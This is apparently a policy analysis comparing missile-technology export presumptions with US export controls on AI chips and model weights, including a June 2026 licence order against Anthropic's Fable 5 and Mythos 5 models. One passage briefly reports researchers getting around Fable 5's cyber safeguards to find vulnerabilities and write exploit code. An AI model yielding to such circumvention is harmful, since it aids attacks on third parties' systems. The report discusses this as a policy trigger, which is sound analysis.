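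The buyers are the best evidence for the claim. China has exported armed drones to about 18 countries, according to the Takshashila Institution, and the main buyers include Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Of those four, only Pakistan is a major importer of Chinese arms overall. The other three buy most of their weapons elsewhere but bought drones from China. Iraq, another American partner, carried out the first successful combat strike with the Chinese CH-4, at Ramadi, according to The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021). These countries most likely turned to China for this one weapon because the United States was refusing to supply it. *China's Drone Diplomacy* calls China a supplier "of last resort", which fits these purchases.

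Pakistan is different. It buys so much from China that it would probably have bought Chinese drones anyway.

Price must explain part of the rest. Chinese drones generally cost much less than a Reaper, and an air force that wants to watch a desert border or strike lightly armed insurgents may not need the better aircraft. But price alone doesn't explain the choices of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy some of the most expensive fighters in the world.

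Conditions on use are a stronger rival explanation. Under its 2015 export policy, the United States required buyers to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and not to use military drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. It could also cut off spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that broke the rules. China sets fewer conditions, and a retired Chinese general quoted by Horowitz and colleagues presented this as one of China's main advantages in selling arms. A government planning strikes that Washington would object to had a reason to prefer a Chinese drone even if an American one was available. However, the Gulf monarchies accept American conditions on their fighter jets, so conditions probably weren't decisive for every purchase.

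It is also unclear how much the strong presumption of denial held back American drone sales. China says the drones it exports fall just below the Category I threshold, although press and expert reports cited by the Congressional Research Service name it as an exporter of Category I drones. If China's description is accurate, the presumption would not have applied to most of those drones even if China had been a Partner, and American companies could have offered something similar under case-by-case review. American companies sold few armed drones of any size, which suggests that other American policies, or a product range built around larger aircraft, also held back sales.

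Turkey's rise as a drone exporter rests mostly on the Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I payload. CNAS attributes the drone's success to short delivery times and good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that Chinese exports tailed off as Turkey took over the market. So a cheap Turkish drone, rather than the return of American competition, cut into China's sales.

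In July 2020, American officials stopped applying the presumption to slower drones, but CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. This suggests that the presumption wasn't the main obstacle to American sales. The evidence isn't conclusive, because arms deals take years and many buyers had already trained their crews on Chinese or Turkish aircraft by 2020, so a refusal in 2013 could still have been reducing American sales in 2023.

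On this evidence, American refusals led some wealthy partners in the Middle East to buy large armed drones from China, and the presumption was one reason for those refusals. The presumption did little to limit the number of countries with such drones, because other suppliers were willing to sell them. But the evidence doesn't show that the presumption created China's drone industry. There is even less evidence that it created Turkey's, because Turkey's bestselling drone was in a class that the presumption had never covered.

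## Default licensing stances in AI export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, as well as exports of flow-forming machines and civilian drones. It uses the same terms for its stance on chips as for missile technology, such as a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. But its defaults for chips depend mostly on the recipient, and it has changed them far more often than the MTCR Partners have changed theirs.

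### The Diffusion framework of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to a law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Exemptions and caps then divided the world into three groups:

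| Group | Examples | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Exempt from the restrictions |
| About 120 other countries | United Arab Emirates | Capped |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Barred |

The numbers come from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, which describes the last group as facing a prohibition. BIS called its stance on China a presumption of denial, so describing it as a prohibition is the same mistake as reading the MTCR's presumption as a ban.

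For countries in the middle group, BIS was to presume approval while a country's purchases stayed within its cap, and to refuse applications that would exceed it. A cap is more exact than the MTCR's "rare occasions", because each approval reduces how much can be approved later.

The framework's default depended more on the destination country than on the chip, while the MTCR's depends on the item. An American company could send the same processor freely to Canada, within a cap to the Emirates, and hardly ever to China. The favoured group also didn't match the MTCR's membership. It had only 18 countries, so it left out at least 16 of America's 34 fellow Partners.

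The rule also created a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS measured how advanced a model was by the computation used to train it and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. BIS was to presume denial for exports of these weights, although companies based in the allied countries could generally receive them without a licence. Weights that a developer had published for anyone to download needed no licence, much as the MTCR Annex leaves out published information.

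BIS never decided an application under the AI diffusion rule's licensing policies. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May, under President Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

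Writers disagree about whether BIS has rescinded the rule. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says that BIS did so in May 2025. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes only a policy of not enforcing it. BIS's July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates supports Mayer Brown's account. At that point the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, which BIS was choosing to enforce only for certain destinations and companies.

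BIS picks those destinations using country groups that predate its AI rules. It requires chip licences for countries in group D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (arms embargoes, including China), unless they also belong to a favoured group. It also requires licences for exports to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. A country's missile technology listing can therefore determine whether exporters need a licence to send AI chips there. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 because exporters weren't sure whether the suspension of the Diffusion rule had also freed them to sell to Chinese companies abroad. The licence requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion rule.

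### Chips for China, from presumed denial to case-by-case review

The US government first imposed controls on AI chips for China by private letter, telling the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in August 2022 that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips there. Such "is-informed" letters impose a licence requirement on the company that receives them. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to the law and policy site Just Security. In October 2022 the government published a rule with a presumption of denial.

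Nvidia then designed chips to fall below the export threshold, as GEC-Marconi had done with its missile for the Emirates. The 2022 threshold combined a chip's computing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test, which covered those versions too, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the new threshold. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. That August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

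The legal news site JD Supra reported that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more capable chip, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two technical limits that are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau.

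To qualify, a chip must be under two limits. The first is a "total processing performance" of 21,000, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000, which is under the limit. A chip twice as fast scores 32,000, so BIS still presumes denial. The second limit is a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data, of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

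BIS probably set these limits to fit particular products. It names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that fall within them, and the president had already promised to allow both. The MTCR's 500 kg threshold, by contrast, came from an estimate of warhead weight.

An applicant also has to certify a long list of things. The main ones are:

- Exports will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them.
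- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in processing power.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer screens its customers and keeps the chips physically secure.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment before it leaves the United States.

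For example, if American customers had received 800,000 H200s by the date of an application, exports of that chip to China could total 400,000. The allowance grows with American sales, so it limits China's share of the supply but sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can acquire.

The conditions also bring back some control over model weights, eight months after BIS abandoned its general rule on them. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement before it can pass weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application.

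An MTCR Partner that approves a Category I export needs binding undertakings from the recipient's government. For these chip exports, the exporter makes the promises, based partly on what the Chinese buyer tells it. An American laboratory can reliably verify a chip's speed, which is the easiest condition to check, but it cannot test whether a military institute will later rent time on the chip under another name. The Bureau of Industry and Security has committed to routinely confirming the accuracy of "relevant elements" of the certifications. But GAO found that officials had made no follow-up visits for 480 conditional missile and drone licences, which is a reason to wait for evidence that the Bureau is making these checks.

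An application still faces a presumption of denial if it lacks the certifications or a commitment to provide them before export, if it is for a more powerful chip, or if the chips would be shipped to China from a third country. BIS also kept the presumption for companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies when they buy chips for use in other countries. A Chinese cloud company can therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia. This is strange if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can compute, since American officials could presumably inspect a data centre more easily in Malaysia than in Shanghai.

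The president's fee helps explain the requirement to ship from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a chip has to enter the country before it can pass through an American laboratory. When the government changed the licensing policy, it also raised tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

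Like the 2020 policy on slow drones, the January rule left the item on the control list and changed only how officials review applications to export it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are "more likely to submit licenses" under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. The agency thus acknowledged that a strict default deters exporters from applying, as the jump in missile-related applications in 2000 had suggested.

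A looser default doesn't guarantee sales, however. When BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That benefit also depends on Beijing, which may prefer that its companies buy Chinese chips.

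### Named companies in the United Arab Emirates

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS still requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Emirates, but not for recipients on a list:

| Recipient | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under a licence exception |
|---|---|---|
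| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone else | No | No |

The company that receives a shipment and every end user must be on the list. If Microsoft imported chips for a data centre and an unlisted Emirati firm was to be an end user, the exporter would need a licence. Restrictions on dangerous end uses and users still apply. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some press reports that the rule made advanced chips licence-free for the Emirates in general.

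A listed company does not have to apply for a license, so there is no default stance. BIS weighs the reasons for and against only when it decides whether to list the company, not for each shipment. List entries set no limit on quantity, so a listed company could import ten chips or a hundred thousand. The Diffusion framework would have exempted small orders but capped larger ones.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS describes this as a case-by-case assessment of American interests and the company's compliance record. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications, have no stated role.

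BIS approved G42 and Core42 on the unusual expectation that they will become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they don't, they must apply again to stay on the list. BIS still requires a licence for exports of chips and servers involving MGX, another Emirati company, but announced that it "intends to favorably review" them, which is close to a presumption of approval for a single firm.

BIS gives several reasons for trusting the Emirates: military cooperation against Iran, investment in the United States, an AI agreement between the two governments in May 2025, and the country's own export controls. BIS also has an export control officer stationed there. Military cooperation and investment have little to do with whether chips will stay where the exporter sent them.

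The same rule loosened missile controls. BIS took the Emirates off its D:4 list of countries of missile concern, although they are not an MTCR Partner. Exporters still need a licence to send listed missile technology there, but they can use more licence exceptions. For example, an American company can now take a controlled drone to an Emirati trade show under the exception for temporary exports. BIS also lifted its controls on unlisted goods meant for Emirati rockets and drones with a range of 300 km or more, except where other end-use rules apply. The Emirates now get some of the most favourable treatment in American export rules, even though their purchase of the Black Shaheen missile caused one of the regime's worst disputes.

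The decision to remove the Emirates from D:4 was about missiles and diplomacy, but it would also have ended the licence requirement for AI chips sent there, because BIS applies that requirement by country group. BIS therefore had to write an exception to keep the requirement in place.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The Commerce Department cut off access to both three days later.

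Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required an individual licence "until further notice" before any export of the models to any country or any foreign person "wherever located", including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), had to disable both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so Americans lost access too.

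The stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters after seeing the letter. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

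Anthropic disputed the importance of this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, cutting off Fable 5 kept very little from a foreign intelligence service. However, these were the company's tests of its own product, and the government didn't publish the evaluation it relied on. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

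According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal powers for the order. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in particular countries. The second is a weak basis for the order, which also covered people such as a nurse in Portugal or a Canadian engineer in Seattle.

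It was also doubtful whether letting someone use a model is an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but the Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has understood "release" as revealing the technology itself, such as its source code. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. Commerce might reply that a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay responds that a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from ordinary software to its source code, yet the rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a release.

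Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the agency's controls. A bill before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. Together these points make a good case that the letter exceeded Commerce's powers over access. The case would be weaker against a rule on sending weights abroad, because access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard essay accepts. But the administration had already given up the published rule on weights. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June.

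The letter's default is harder to establish. The letter required a licence, but in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties still had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant one and who in the administration could restore access. An applicant who doesn't know the criteria can't tell a presumption of denial from a case-by-case review. In practice, the letter worked as a ban until officials changed their minds.

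They did so in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and lifted the requirement so that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions were on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards.

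On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the diversion risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but according to Lutnick's statement, neither model needed a licence any longer, which ended the requirement after 18 days.

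In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, report serious ways around its safeguards and set aside computing power for government tests. Lutnick mentioned the company's commitments in his letter of 26 June. The public record doesn't show whether he would have lifted the controls without them.

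The letter also affected other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. No public order required this, but OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. In July Kessler told a House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow this process. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the voluntary process is therefore coercive in practice, which is hard to dispute after Kessler's remark.

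Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, and said they did not have to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The MTCR's records are also secret, but exporters can read its Annex and Guidelines. Anthropic had no way to look up the rule that stopped it, since the rule did not exist before the letter arrived.

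### Who could change the defaults, and who shared them

A small number of American officials could change each of these stances, usually with immediate effect:

| Measure | Default | Who could change it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion framework | Exemption, cap or presumed denial, by country | BIS, by a new rule or by not enforcing the old one | Dropped two days before companies had to comply |
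| Most powerful chips for China | Presumption of denial | BIS, by a new rule | Since October 2022 |
| H200-class chips for China | Case-by-case review | BIS, by a new rule | Since January 2026 |
| Listed recipients in the Emirates | No licence | Secretary of commerce, after consulting two other officials | Since July 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence for every foreign person, with no published standard | Secretary of commerce, by letter | 18 days |

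BIS doesn't have to consult the public before it changes an export rule, and the rules on China and the Emirates took effect immediately. BIS can also change a default without a new rule. If it withdraws its approval of a testing laboratory, which it may do at any time and for any reason, exporters that use the laboratory lose their case-by-case review until they find another. By contrast, the wording of the MTCR's Category I presumption can't change without the consent of all 35 Partners, although the United States bypassed it for drones.

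None of the AI defaults came from an agreement among supplier governments. The closest was the rule for the Emirates, which followed an understanding with the buyer. The published rules contain no equivalent of the MTCR's no-undercut policy, so other governments need not consult the United States before allowing a sale it has refused.

The United States has needed less help from other governments to control chips because its rules still apply after the chips leave the country. BIS requires licences for "reexports" and for transfers within another country, so a firm in Singapore that wants to send an American AI chip on to China needs American permission, whatever Singapore's law allows. This works without the other government's agreement as long as the best chips are American.

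Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated in June at depending on decisions made in Washington. It also reports that American officials worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is an MTCR Partner and was one of the 18 allies that the Diffusion framework had exempted from its chip limits, but its citizens lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else.

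## Whether AI control tiers should carry different presumptions

Supplier governments could copy the MTCR's structure by dividing controlled AI technology into two tiers. The top tier would be a short list with a strong presumption of denial, regardless of the export's purpose or buyer. Officials would review applications for everything else on the control list case by case, with no default answer. American chip rules instead set their defaults mainly by recipient.

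The proposal claims that some AI items deserve a stricter default than others, and that the item rather than the buyer should determine which default applies. The first claim is convincing for a few items, and the second is weaker.

### What the top tier could contain

The obvious candidate for the strictest presumption is the weights of the most capable models, if the developer has kept them private. Weights resemble a missile in that the recipient can use them at once. Unlike a missile, one set of weights also lets the recipient run as many copies as its chips allow and retrain them for new purposes. In this respect weights are closer to a missile production facility controlled under the MTCR, because the recipient no longer needs the supplier.

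The Diffusion framework identified advanced models by the computation used to train them. Rules about training have to rely on some such proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). That reason doesn't apply to exports, because by the time a company asks to send weights abroad, the model exists and officials can test it. They could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for, which is why Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer computation as the main trigger. Officials could use computation to decide which models to test, then use the test results to assign each model's tier.

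Very large chip clusters fit less well, because companies export chips and the buyer connects them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that leading developers now use clusters of about 100,000 chips, which cost three to five billion dollars and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. If the top tier began at 100,000 chips, a buyer could keep each order far below the threshold by ordering 5,000 at a time. Missile buyers have done something similar. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford, 2022) describes how countries such as North Korea and Iran moved from buying listed items to buying components just below the control thresholds and assembling them at home.

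Officials would therefore have to count the chips a buyer already had, including those from other suppliers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a registry of the most advanced chips, which he thinks could start with reports from only six companies. Without a registry, a cluster threshold would mainly catch buyers who told the truth about their plans.

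The MTCR's ban on exporting production facilities has two possible counterparts in AI, and chipmaking equipment is the closer one. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while the equipment to make them can supply a country for much longer. But the MTCR's ban covers every destination, and an equally wide ban on chipmaking equipment would severely damage the industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, so the Netherlands has to be able to export to Taiwan. Any ban would need to exempt the places that already make chips, so it would depend partly on the recipient.

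Training methods are the other candidate. If AI controls exempted published research, as the MTCR does, they would cover only secrets such as a company's training code and its engineers' knowledge. Woodward and Rogoyski write that American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software. They expect experts who move abroad to weaken AI controls in the same way. Officials could refuse a licence to export training code, but stopping the engineer who wrote it from taking a job abroad would be much harder. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence as well as its spread, would prohibit the relevant research altogether.

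### The argument for a presumption of denial

The argument has four steps:

1. Some AI transfers can't be undone.
2. For those transfers, a wrong approval costs more than a wrong denial.
3. Officials should therefore refuse them unless the case for approval is strong.
4. If all suppliers share this default, a buyer that one of them refuses can't simply go to another.

The first premise is clearly true of weights. A government can ask for them back, but it can't confirm that the recipient has deleted every copy. The developer's built-in safeguards don't solve this, since anyone who holds the weights can train those safeguards out.

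Chips are different. Belfield argues that buyers can't usefully stockpile them, because each generation is soon out of date and a company that can't buy the next one falls behind. A supplier that regrets a sale can therefore refuse the next order. Suppliers might eventually be able to restrict chips they have already sold, too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that shut down or slow down unless they receive a new digital licence after a set amount of work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends chips that need periodic authorisation, as a supplement to export controls. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. For now, a supplier can limit the damage from a bad chip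 sale but can't reverse the sale.

This difference can justify different defaults even when officials are equally confident about both exports. Suppose they think that each export is 80 percent likely to turn out well, in which case it brings a benefit of 1 per year. They can approve it now, or wait a year and find out whether it would have turned out well. Let p be the probability of a good outcome, B the yearly benefit and H the total harm if the export turns out badly. Approving now beats waiting when

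p × B > (1 − p) × H.

If the harm from a bad approval of model weights is permanent, H might be 10. Approving now then has an expected benefit of 0.8 and an expected harm of 0.2 × 10, or 2, so officials should wait. If they can cut off a chip buyer after a year, H might be only 2. The expected harm is then 0.4, which is less than the expected benefit, so they should approve. These numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that officials would learn the truth within a year. If they learned nothing by waiting, reversibility would matter only because it affects the size of the harm.

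Premise 2 also depends on how much harm a refusal does. Woodward and Rogoyski think this harm is growing because countries increasingly need the best models to defend their networks. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. For years the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. If a presumption of denial led allies to develop rival models, each wrong refusal would have helped create another supplier. The premise is therefore strongest when the weights would go to a recipient with weak security or uncertain intentions, and doubtful when they would go to a close ally.

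Nuclear exports provide some support for the fourth premise. Ford reports that the United States and Japan require buyers of nuclear technology to accept stricter international inspections, but China, Russia and South Korea don't. He complains that this lets suppliers with looser rules use irresponsibility as a marketing tool. Belfield fears the AI equivalent, a "compute haven" that attracts developers by offering chips without oversight. But a shared default would help only if the main suppliers accepted it, and the two countries that produce the leading models are rivals.

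### Thresholds that age, and other suppliers

A fixed threshold for AI would go out of date much faster than the MTCR's 500 kg and 300 km thresholds did. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10^25.

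These trends are reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit on computation as algorithms improve, to keep models below a fixed level of danger. Belfield expects thresholds to rise, so that regulators look at only the few most advanced systems. An export control that aims to keep a lead should also raise its threshold, since refusing to export weights achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model.

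Weights that anyone can download are already fairly capable, but in July 2026 refusing to export the best closed models' weights still withheld some capability. That month, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. In another test, it never took full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap. This is still the right comparison for an export decision, because someone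 who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards too.

Governments could therefore keep a set of weights in the top tier only while it was clearly more capable than the best weights available for download. A rival could then remove every model from the tier by publishing a strong one, but by then the presumption would protect little.

The comparison also partly answers the objection that buyers will find another supplier, as many buyers of armed drones did. Chips have fewer alternative suppliers than most controlled goods. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. For models, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index whose 50 top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. A presumption of denial could work while so few suppliers exist,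 and governments should move an item out of the top tier once outsiders sell an equivalent. Governments would have to judge equivalence themselves, because a company that wants to export can usually name a foreign product it considers just as good.

### Will officials turn the presumption into a ban?

The MTCR's history suggests that AI control tiers should perhaps carry different presumptions, since American officials first hardened the Category I presumption and then stopped applying it to slower drones. AI officials could tighten and relax a presumption much faster, judging by Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which needed a licence for 18 days.

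However, that episode involved no stated presumption. Officials can refuse everything under a case-by-case standard or under no standard at all. The MTCR's presumption caused trouble because there was no published account of what would overcome it, so exporters had nothing to cite when officials hardened it, nor did critics when officials abandoned it.

### Does the recipient matter more than the item?

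Ford thinks governments should put more weight on the destination. He argues that China is trying to erase the line between its civilian economy and its military, so checking whether a Chinese buyer is a civilian company achieves little. His history of COCOM, the Western arrangement that restricted exports to the Communist bloc from 1949, offers a precedent. COCOM's rules were tougher on China than on the Soviet Union until 1972, but by 1983 it was treating China as a "friendly, nonaligned country".

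That history also shows how quickly governments change their minds about a recipient. COCOM favoured China in the 1980s, but Ford now wants to restrict exports to it. A government that exports model weights can't expect them to wear out, as it could with a machine sold to China in 1985.

Theft is another reason to consider the item. Belfield cites a five-level scale of weight security from the research organisation RAND and reports that no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. A company below that level can't be confident of keeping out organised criminals or dishonest staff. If AI developers struggled to protect their weights, an allied ministry could have the weights stolen even if it kept every promise it had made. Officials can infer a recipient's intentions from its friendliness, but not its ability to protect the weights. The recipient's identity matters more for chips, which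 are harder to steal in useful numbers and easier to replace.

### Remote access

A foreign customer can use a model or rent chips without receiving either, and this probably doesn't count as an export. Ansari lists cloud access among the things that chip export controls can't prevent by themselves. A strict top tier could therefore stop a buyer from importing 100,000 chips but still let it rent the same number in another country.

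This is less damaging than it looks, because the supplier can withdraw remote access. The case for presuming denial rests on irreversibility, so it doesn't apply here. Wrongly denying an ally the weights also does less harm if the ally can still use the model remotely. Scher and colleagues would let even countries outside their proposed agreement use chips remotely, because inspectors would be monitoring the chips, but they would allow a stricter rule if necessary.

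The June 2026 letter to Anthropic weakened this answer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned afterwards that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Access is a good substitute for weights only if the customer can rely on it, and the supplier's power to withdraw access makes it safer but less reliable. Governments could reduce this problem by promising notice periods or agreeing in advance on the grounds for cutting off an ally.

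### Three applications under four designs

Two presumptions by item are only one possible arrangement. There are at least three others:

- One default with tiered reporting: officials review every application case by case, but notify other suppliers individually about the most sensitive exports and report the rest in totals.
- Presumptions by recipient: officials presume approval for allies, presume denial for rivals and decide case by case for everyone else.
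- A ban on production capability only: officials refuse all exports of advanced chipmaking equipment and unpublished training methods, except to places that already make advanced chips, and review everything else case by case.

Three hypothetical applications illustrate the differences. In the first, an American developer wants to send the weights of its best unpublished model to an allied defence ministry, which hopes to protect the country's power grid with a model that no foreigner can switch off. In the second, a company wants to sell 40,000 AI chips to a commercial data centre in a country that is neither an ally nor a rival. The data centre already has 70,000 chips and rents them to customers around the world. In the third, a company wants to sell lithography machines to a rival country's new state-backed factory, which says it will make phone chips.

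For the design with two presumptions by item, suppose that the top tier holds closed weights, clusters above 100,000 chips and advanced chipmaking equipment.

| Design | Weights to an allied ministry | Chips to a commercial data centre | Chipmaking equipment to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default, tiered reporting | Case by case, with individual notice | Case by case, with notice | Case by case, with individual notice |
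| Two presumptions by item | Presumed denial | Case by case, or presumed denial if existing chips count | Presumed denial |
| Presumptions by recipient | Presumed approval | Case by case | Presumed denial |
| Ban on production capability | Case by case | Case by case | Refused |

Tiered reporting is the only option that leaves the equipment sale open. The decision would fall to the government whose company would earn money from the sale, and other governments could object but not stop it. Reporting alone is therefore a poor choice for an export that could increase a rival's chip supply for many years.

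The decision on the chip sale depends on facts that none of the designs settles in advance. The host country may be friendly while one of the data centre's tenants works for a hostile army. Officials would need to know whether the operator checks its customers and would notice misuse. If the threshold counts chips the operator already owns, the order brings its total to 110,000 and triggers a presumption of denial, although a rival with 50,000 chips could place the same order and avoid the presumption. Case-by-case review suits this application better, particularly as officials can refuse the next order if the operator breaks its promises.

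The designs differ most in how they treat the weights. If the presumption depends on the recipient, the ministry starts from approval, and officials might never look hard at the ministry's security. If it depends on the item, the ministry has to explain why remote access won't do and show that it can protect the weights at least as well as the developer. After June 2026 it has a decent answer on remote access, so officials applying the presumption honestly might approve this request as a rare exception. The ban on production capability leaves the application to case-by-case review, unless officials decide that weights are themselves a means of production, in which case they would refuse the ministry however good its reasons.

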